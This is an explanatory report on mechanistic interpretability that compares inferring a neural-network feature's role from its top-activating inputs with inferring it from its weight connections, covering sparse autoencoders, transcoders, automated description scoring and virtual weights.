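# Inferring What a Neural Network Feature Does: Circuit Connections versus Activation Patterns

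## Features, circuits and what counts as a feature's role

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers divide a network's internal activity into small units called features and try to establish what each one contributes to the computation. They use two kinds of evidence: records of which inputs activate a feature (activation evidence), and the weights that connect the feature to inputs, outputs and other features (wiring evidence).

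Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary lab notes, describes two features in a language model that both became active on the question "What is the color of grass?". Both fire on the word "green" and on text about green, much of it computer code. Both directly raise the probability of green-related words, and they sit in similar middle layers of the model. A researcher who had only these records would give the two features the same label and credit both with the model's answer, "Green". But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed each feature in turn, only one mattered to that answer. The two features therefore do different jobs, and explaining what a feature's job consists of requires some terminology.

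### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier neurons by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

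Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. In the standard description, used in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), every block reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything earlier blocks have written. At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

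The current use of "feature" and "circuit" comes largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest case is a single neuron. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

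Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons by using a different but overlapping combination of neurons for each feature. Olah and colleagues saw this happen in InceptionV1, where the layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

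Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must choose among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always chooses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the features are not in superposition, so a network built to avoid superposition could still have neurons that no single label describes.

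### Where the features come from

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, a researcher needs a way to find them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool. It is a separate, small network that the researcher trains on recorded activations from one layer of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain:

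x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, and the penalty pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation samples and produced dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

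This training procedure does not take into account what the model does with the activations afterwards. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE feature could in theory capture a pattern in the text that is irrelevant to the network's function, so they check a feature's influence on the output separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. An SAE therefore gives a usable set of features, but not necessarily the only correct one. SAEs are not always better than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

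A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input, again with only a few features active at a time. It therefore stands in for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at one point. The two green features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used in *Circuit Tracing* to replace all of a model's MLP blocks. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Because a transcoder only approximates the computation it replaces, a claim about one of its features applies to the original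 model only as far as the approximation holds.

Every SAE or transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature activates: the tool takes the vector's dot product with the incoming activations (multiplying entry by entry and summing), adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is too low. The decoder vector, scaled by the feature's activation, is what the feature contributes. A single neuron's incoming and outgoing weights play the same roles. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, observe that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. They treat a feature as the pair of vectors, because reading from the residual stream and writing into it are distinct operations, and either side can be interpretable without the other. Using both vectors also makes it possible to calculate the virtual weight,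 which measures how strongly one feature connects to another.

### Trigger, effect and place in a circuit

Researchers can describe what a feature does in at least three ways. They can name its trigger, which is the property of the input that activates it. They can name its effect, which is what changes downstream when the feature activates or when a researcher alters it. They can also describe its place in a circuit, which consists of the earlier features that drive it and the later features that use it (Olah and colleagues call these later features its clients). A full account of a feature's role covers all of these, though researchers often establish one and infer the rest.

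A feature's trigger is rarely just a word or a symbol. Anthropic's researchers describe an "eye" feature on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal. It activates on the character @, but only when the preceding lines show that the text is a face drawn in typed characters. It also activates in SVG code, a text format for graphics, on a shape that follows the circle of a face. In both cases the trigger is the depiction of an eye, which the model has to infer from context.

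In the easiest cases, a feature promotes the same kind of text that activates it. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature most increases the logits of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. Ablating the feature, which means setting its activation to zero, made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. "Arabic script" is therefore a good label for both what activates the feature and what it promotes.

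The same small model has a feature that no single label describes. It fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation strings such as @pone.0082392, and it predicts the full stop that comes next. Someone might call it a journal feature or a punctuation feature, depending on whether they looked only at its trigger or only at its effect. Sometimes the trigger and effect make sense only together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. The combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

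Practitioners pick out the features behind a behaviour using scores that measure how strongly each feature is associated with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that a stronger association does not necessarily mean a larger change in the behaviour when someone intervenes on the feature.

For some features, the most informative description is their place in a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features for the individual words promote a middle set of features, each of which stands for writing the first letter of one word in the correct position, and these promote a feature for writing "DAG". The middle features are hard to describe without mentioning both their inputs and the feature they promote. Liu and Deng discuss a more extreme kind. By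 writing into the residual stream, a feature can change which other positions a token attends to in the next layer, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token. Such a feature can have a precise role in directing the flow of information even though neither its encoder vector nor its decoder vector lines up with any recognisable token.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) classify features by distinguishing what triggers them from what they affect. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, while output features mainly influence the tokens it produces. To sort features, they first pass each feature's decoder vector through the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix (the logit lens) and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits, then calculate two scores.

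The input score uses activation records and is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in the list. The output score uses an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. They multiply that token's probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is how much the amplification increases this product.

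Two features from Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, illustrate the extremes. One fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly 0. Amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

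Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reverses in roughly the last third. Both scores are low in the layers between, which would fit features whose role is to pass information between other features.

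The two labels are narrower than they sound, because both scores depend on the same list of 20 tokens. A feature can have a clear trigger and still get a low input score. The "pone" feature, for example, would presumably score close to zero on input because it fires on one token and promotes another. Similarly, a feature with a low output score can still affect the text. Amplifying the "primary" feature changed the text drastically, but it did so through "school", a word that follows "primary" in ordinary English.

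The input score of Arad and colleagues also depends on the model. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so even an early feature's decoder vector can resemble the tokens that activate the feature. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices. Liu and Deng found that the decoder vectors of its early features almost never point to a coherent group of output tokens, although the encoder vectors of many of these features match a coherent group of input tokens. Llama therefore also shows the division between early recognition and late prediction, but the input score would probably miss many of the early features.

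### The population of inputs

Activation evidence depends on the distribution, which is the population of inputs from which a researcher draws examples, such as web text, photographs or chatbot conversations. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a large text collection with so many scientific papers that at least one token in 10,000 is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal. In a collection of novels, the "pone" feature would hardly ever fire, and a researcher might well class it as dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count this among the pitfalls of relying on activating inputs, as well as the inconsistent descriptions of the same feature that different datasets can produce.

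What a feature does once active can also vary with the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from programming to describe this. A value-like feature relates to fixed information. A feature for Paris, for example, may matter in much the same way whether the text is about capitals or tourism. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying an earlier word, so the token it helps to produce depends on the context. Whether a copying feature "does the same thing" in two texts depends on whether one means its operation, which stays the same, or its output, which varies.

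This report addresses two questions. First, what must be true for a researcher to infer a feature's role from its activations, or from its connections? Second, if the researcher has examined activations on only one distribution, does the inference from them require the feature to play the same role on every distribution?

Wiring evidence only partly avoids the second difficulty. The weights are the same for every input, but a connection transmits nothing while the feature at its start is inactive, and which features are active depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage of fixed weights with a hypothetical experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames is, on one input, an important cause of a later feature's activation. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another input, or whether the Polish one would sometimes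 fire without activating the later feature. The weights provide evidence about all of these cases at once.

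## Inferring a role from the inputs that activate a feature

Researchers usually begin with activation evidence. They run a corpus (a large collection of text or images) through the network, record how strongly the feature activates on each input, and look at the inputs with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. If nearly all of these mention watermelons, researchers use "watermelon" as the label for the feature's trigger, and often for its whole role.

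### From a corpus to a scored description

A person can read the examples for a few dozen features, but some SAEs have a million. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) therefore used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-2 XL first processes tens of thousands of text excerpts. GPT-4, as the "explainer", receives the excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description. GPT-4 then acts as the "simulator" and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some text, given only the description and the text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the two are unrelated.

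Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain two choices that affect what such a score means. First, the explainer sees the strongest examples because random ones led to worse descriptions. Second, Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, because most neurons are inactive on most text and a random sample contains too few activations for reliable scoring. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

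Later pipelines keep this structure and cost far less. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the price of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with the open-weight model Llama 3.1, against roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Many pipelines also ask the judging model an easier question than the activation on every token. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four scores:

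| Score | What the judging model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation with the true activations |
| Detection | Decides whether each passage activates the feature | How well it separates activating from inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens fit the description | How well it separates correct from incorrect marks |
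| Purity | Rates how well passages match the description | Whether the highest activations fall on matching passages |

SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses a form of detection. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, a model writes a description from examples and then predicts which sequences in a held-out set activate the feature. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct.

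Some pipelines use more than the strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer model up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activations. A second model tests the description on up to 50 activating examples, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones on which another feature with a similar decoder vector fires. The harder examples expose descriptions that are too broad, such as "fruit" for a feature that fires only on watermelons.

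A high score can be weaker evidence than it looks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature records. The website crops each activating example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so its middle token is nearly always marked. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on activating and on inactive examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and under a more cautious reconstruction the rule scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models.

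But descriptions do carry some information. On ordinary text without this cue, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

### Five premises

Suppose that a description scores well even by this standard. The step from "this feature fires on inputs with property P" to "this feature's role in the network concerns P" still rests on five premises:

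1. The sample covers the cases that matter.
2. The strong activations represent the rest of the feature's behaviour.
3. Property P causes the feature to fire, and does not merely accompany whatever does.
4. The trigger reveals the effect.
5. The feature is a unit that the network itself uses.

A claim about the trigger needs only premises 1 to 3. A claim about the effect also needs premise 4, and a claim about how the network's own computation is organised needs premise 5.

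### What the sample leaves out

A set of photographs full of clocks could lead someone to mistake a curve detector for a clock detector. Text corpora carry the same risk, and van der Ben and colleagues measured how much description scores depend on the sample. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time, using SAE features from the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and treated values below 0.5 as poor.

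For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation was 0.03 across the Pile, C4 (a second web collection), Wikipedia and program code. It was −0.02 across different samples of examples from the same corpus. Detection scores were somewhat more consistent, at 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across samples. The average score over all features barely changed, so reporting only averages hides the inconsistency in individual features' scores.

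Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on program code may specialise in prose. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, yet the ten features with the best simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict. Specialisation also cannot explain why new examples from the same corpus change the ranking.

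A description can be correct even if its score varies widely, and in this experiment the descriptions stayed similar in meaning while the scores changed. The experiment undermines the use of one sample to decide which descriptions to trust. A later section discusses whether a sample that "covers the cases that matter" has to cover every distribution.

### When the strongest examples mislead

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) states premise 2 explicitly: the passages that activate a feature most "are assumed to represent the feature's core semantic meaning". This assumption can make a feature look more selective than it is. Almost everything that strongly activates the Arabic-script feature from the previous section is Arabic, but about a fifth of all the tokens that activate it are not, and a reader of the top examples would hardly see them.

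The problem is worse for polysemantic neurons, because one trigger may fill the whole list of top examples and hide the others. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the activating examples into single concepts, grouping the concepts, and using the neuron's activations to revise a description of each group. The resulting descriptions correlate better with the true activations than single-pass descriptions do.

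Even a feature with one clear trigger may fire on only some of the inputs that contain that trigger. Activating examples cannot show this, because the feature fired on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fire on new texts that resemble their activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 examples from 2 million tokens of text, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with weights based on activation strength. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it to write similar texts, and ran the new texts through the model under study. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires. The prompt contained no description of the feature, so a bad description could not cause a low sensitivity score.

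The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features Tian and colleagues tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. Someone who relied on the usual evidence would have counted all 82 as well understood.

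A low value could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues gave human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with control texts, without telling them which were which. The judges rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature, and called only one of the 62 unrelated.

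One known cause of such failures is feature absorption. Because training penalises active features, an SAE with both a "maths" feature and an "algebra" feature can learn to activate only "algebra" on algebra texts, leaving "maths" inactive even though those texts are about maths. Larger dictionaries contain more such specialised features, which may be why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million.

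The 6% figure applies only to features that passed a strict filter. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 90% of its examples still activated it when trimmed to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. This excluded 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs. The short excerpts that people and explainer models usually read often lack context that the excluded features need to fire.

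### Triggers and correlates

The sensitivity results also bear on premise 3. If a new text has every property a reader can see in the examples and the feature still does not fire, those properties are not enough to make it fire. A reader can also make the opposite error, crediting a feature with a sophisticated trigger when it responds to something simpler that tends to occur in the same texts. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that its descriptions only state a correlation, and that even high-scoring ones could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

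Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this error in features that researchers associate with reasoning. They found the features in the usual way, by comparing activations on chains of reasoning with activations on other text, and selected the 100 with the largest standardised difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary text with no reasoning in it. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. A feature that responds to "wait" will look like a reasoning feature in any corpus where chains of reasoning contain "wait" and other texts do not.

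Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for 248 features that had passed this test. The model guessed what really triggered each feature and wrote two kinds of text. The first contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and it counted as a counterexample if the activation reached half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning examples. The second paraphrased a reasoning text in a way meant to silence the feature, and it counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. All 248 features failed. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

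This might happen often because of the sparsity penalty used in SAE training. Suppose that the activations on reasoning texts have a component of fixed size a along one cue direction, and a varying component of overall size b spread over k − 1 other directions, so that each of those carries only about b/√(k − 1). With a sparsity penalty of strength λ, the best sparse description sets every coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. As k grows, the varied content of reasoning drops below that threshold while the cue stays above it. This argument assumes a perfect set of directions and does not model how an SAE learns them, so it describes only a possible mechanism.

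The search for counterexamples stopped once it had three of each kind, so it shows that none of the 248 features strictly tracks reasoning, but not how often each would err on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that several features might represent reasoning together, or that one feature might mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning. But the test shows that a large difference in activation between two corpora is poor evidence for premise 3, and that editing inputs is a better way to check it. Automated systems can also edit inputs. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, generates and edits images, records how a unit's activation changes, and uses the results to plan its next experiment.

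### From trigger to effect

Suppose a neuron fires on full stops and the first three premises hold. OpenAI's summary uses this case to show what its descriptions omit. The neuron might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The neuron's top-activating examples, description and score would be the same either way.

Bills and colleagues did define a second score that involves an intervention. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

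ablation score = 1 − (output change with predicted activations) / (output change with average activation)

Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the average. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation instead. The ablation score gives more weight to errors that alter the output, but it does not test claims about the neuron's effect. The description "fires on full stops" could score 1 whether the neuron capitalises words or counts sentences, because a perfect score requires only correct predictions of when the neuron fires.

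*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 descriptions causally. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron mediates the named concept inside the model, so that changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even for the most confident descriptions, changing the neuron had little or no such effect. These descriptions also had high error rates for when the neurons fire, so some of the causal tests may have failed because the description named the wrong trigger. The tests targeted single neurons, and if a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one may do little even when its description is right.

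The inputs that activate an SAE or transcoder feature also may not show what effect it has. The two green features had almost identical activation records, but only one of them influenced the answer about grass. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their candidate reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the respective features amplified. This is weak evidence by itself, because strong amplification can damage a model's output whatever the feature does, and Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test of reasoning.

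### Features of the activations and features of the model

Critics of this approach distinguish features of the activations, which summarise statistical patterns in a layer's activity, from features of the model, which are the units in which the network computes. The two can differ because the activations depend on the data as well as on the network. If two input variables always lie on a complicated curve, the activations will lie on a transformed version of that curve, even if the network treats the variables as independent.

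An MLP layer that takes a number x and has to output x² shows the difference between activation patterns and circuit connections. Each of its ten neurons computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b. The output is w·h, where h is the vector of activations and w is the vector of output weights. As x varies, the activations also vary along the nine directions perpendicular to w, but those changes don't affect the output. Training an SAE on the activations alone does not single out w.

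An example with three neurons shows this. The neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and their output weights are w = (1, 2, 2). The direction u = (2, −1, 0) is perpendicular to w because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

| x | Activations h | Output w·h | Activation along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 4 |

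The activation along u rises with x, so the top-activating examples are the largest numbers. A researcher could label u "large numbers", and the label would predict activations on new inputs very well. But adding any amount of u to the activations leaves the output unchanged, so the network doesn't use u.

You can find w in this small network by looking at its output weights, but finding the equivalent direction is much harder in a layer that computes many such functions in superposition. If 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and each function needs ten neurons, the functions' ten-dimensional regions of activation space must overlap, and only one direction in each may matter later in the network. The remaining directions would still respond to recognisable inputs, so their top-activating examples could look sensible.

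In the second example, an SAE divides up information that the network does use. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE could learn two colour features and two shape features, with two active on every input, or one feature for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. The resulting "red square" feature fires on all red squares and nothing else, so it passes every test of what activates it, but no later layer treats red squares as a unit.

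SAEs do not always learn combined features. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, separate features would need six activations and combined features nine, so the sparsity penalty would favour the separate ones. But the sparser description may not be the one the network uses, and the activations of one layer cannot show which one is. Defenders of SAEs answer that "red square" still names concepts the network represents, and that a researcher can recover the effect of red by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle". That may be enough to learn what information a layer holds, but it does not support a claim about the role of the "red square" feature.

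Description scores cannot establish premise 5 either. Chen cites a 2026 finding by Heap and colleagues that the standard metrics give good scores to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have not learned to compute anything. Bills and colleagues searched for easily described directions by repeatedly describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description better. In one layer these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search adjusted directions only to match their descriptions, regardless of whether later layers use them.

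The usual reply is that interventions can separate features of the model from features of the data. A researcher changes the feature while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. This works for the squaring network, where changing u has no effect, so the "large numbers" label fails. It works less well for the coloured shapes. Suppose the network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "red" and "square", and the SAE's "red square" direction lies halfway between them. Its dot product with each is about 0.71, so amplifying it makes the network treat the input as both redder and more square. The intervention produces the predicted result even though "red square" is not one of the network's units.

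Two more problems limit what interventions can show. First, the pattern a researcher finds may lie upstream of the features the network uses, so changing it can alter the output even though the network has no unit for it. Second, the best direction for detecting a feature often differs from the best direction for changing it. When features overlap, moving the activations along one feature's direction also changes the others, so an unexpected result may come from a neighbouring feature. Changing only one feature requires moving perpendicular to all the others. To find out whether the network reads colour and shape separately, a researcher needs evidence about what later layers use from the activations.

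## Inferring a role from a feature's connections

A network's weights show what its later layers can pick up from the activations. For example, if a later feature in the coloured-shapes network has an encoder vector that points along "red" and is perpendicular to "square", a researcher can tell without running any input that the feature responds to colour and not to shape. Researchers who use wiring evidence extend this reasoning to infer a feature's trigger from what feeds into it, and its effect from what it feeds into.

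### What each calculation measures

Most of the calculations are dot products between a vector that one part of the model writes into the residual stream and a vector that another part uses to read from it. A positive result means that the first part pushes the second towards activating, a negative result means that it suppresses it, and a result near zero means that the two hardly interact directly. If eᵢ is the encoder vector of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder vector, the main calculations are:

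| Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| eᵢ · embedding of token t | How strongly token t itself pushes feature i to activate |
| dᵢ · unembedding of token t | How much feature i raises the logit of token t |
| dᵢ · eⱼ | How strongly feature i drives a later feature j (the virtual weight) |
| dᵢ × query matrix of a head | How feature i changes which positions its own position attends to |
| dᵢ × key matrix of a head | How feature i changes the attention its position receives from later positions |

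Dunefsky and colleagues call the scores from the first calculation a de-embedding. For one transcoder feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These all come from European surnames, most of them Polish, which suggests the feature fires on such names. The second calculation is the logit lens.

The last two calculations give vectors, because an attention head compares two positions. The head turns the residual stream at one position into a query and the stream at another into a key, and the dot product of the two determines how much the first position attends to the second. If feature i is active at the first position and feature j at the second, the pair adds the following to the attention score:

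fᵢ × fⱼ × (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √n

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the activations, qᵢ is dᵢ times the query matrix, kⱼ is dⱼ times the key matrix, and n is the length of these vectors.

A head's queries and keys determine where it gets its information, and its output-value matrix determines what it copies. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a later feature's encoder vector by the transpose of this matrix, which gives a vector that works like an encoder vector for the earlier position. Its dot products with token embeddings show which tokens would activate the later feature if the head attended to them.

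### One connection in numbers

Suppose that feature A has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a later feature B has the encoder vector (0.5, 0.5, −0.7). Their virtual weight is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.7) = 0.7

On an input where A has an activation of 2, A contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to B's input. Where A is inactive, it contributes nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues write the general rule as a product of two factors:

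contribution of A to B = activation of A × (d_A · e_B)

The activation is the input-dependent part, and the virtual weight is the input-invariant part.

The rule holds because the residual stream is a sum. B's activation is ReLU(e_B · x + b), where x is the residual stream and b is a constant. When B is active, this equals e_B · x + b, and the dot product splits into one term for each earlier block. A transcoder then splits each MLP block's term into one term for each feature.

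SAE features do not allow this split when an MLP block lies between them, because the earlier feature's influence passes through the MLP's neurons. The input determines which of those neurons are active, so the strength of the connection changes from one input to the next. Two transcoder features are connected by a direct path with no neurons in it.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight between two features by adding up every linear path between them, including paths through attention heads as well as the direct path. To make these paths linear, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they take on a particular prompt. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of the contributions it receives, which makes the result easy to interpret. But the weight is no longer the same for every input, because it depends on where the heads attend on that prompt.

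Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides the role of any feature that works mainly by changing them. In the acronym example, the word "National" had little measured influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influenced the attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

### What the inference assumes

The weights are exact numbers, but inferring a role from them requires three premises:

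- The researcher knows the roles of the feature's neighbours.
- The largest weights are the ones that matter.
- Attention, normalisation and other inputs do not overturn the direct connection.

The assumption that we know what a feature's neighbours represent is safest at the two ends of the network, where the neighbours are tokens. Further in, the neighbours are other features, which someone has to label first. If those labels come from top-activating examples, a conclusion drawn from the weights is subject to the weaknesses of activation evidence. If they come from the weights of still earlier features, a mistake in an early layer can spread to the label of every feature that depends on it.

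The premise about large weights is doubtful because superposition makes the vectors of unrelated features overlap, so their virtual weights are rarely zero and sometimes large. In a one-layer transformer, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found both helpful and harmful weights at every size.

Other inputs can cancel a connection's effect. Suppose, in the example with A and B, that B's constant is −1 and another active feature contributes −0.6. B's total input is then 1.4 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.2, so B stays inactive even though A is active and strongly connected to it. Normalisation can also weaken the connection's effect, because it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before the next block reads it. If other features double that size, A's contribution falls from 1.4 to 0.7, although the virtual weight is the same.

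### From weights to a description

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automate this inference with a method called WeightLens. It describes each transcoder feature by a list of tokens, and it needs neither a corpus nor an explainer model. The method starts at the first layer and works upwards, with three steps for each feature:

1. **Compare the feature with tokens.** WeightLens multiplies the encoder vector by all token embeddings and the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix. It keeps the outliers, which it identifies by their z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean. The threshold is 4 for GPT-2 small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Outliers on the encoder side become candidate triggers, and outliers on the decoder side describe the feature's output.
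2. **Compare it with earlier features.** WeightLens calculates the virtual weights from all features in each earlier layer and keeps those with a z-score above 3. The tokens that describe these earlier features also become candidate triggers.
3. **Check the candidates.** WeightLens runs the candidate tokens through the model without any context and discards those that do not activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word.

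Golimblevskaia and colleagues state two assumptions behind these steps. The first is that a connection in the weights is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others, which is a stricter version of the premise about large weights. The second is that if the weights strongly support a token, and the token reflects what the feature inherently does, then the feature should fire on that token in any context, or with no context at all.

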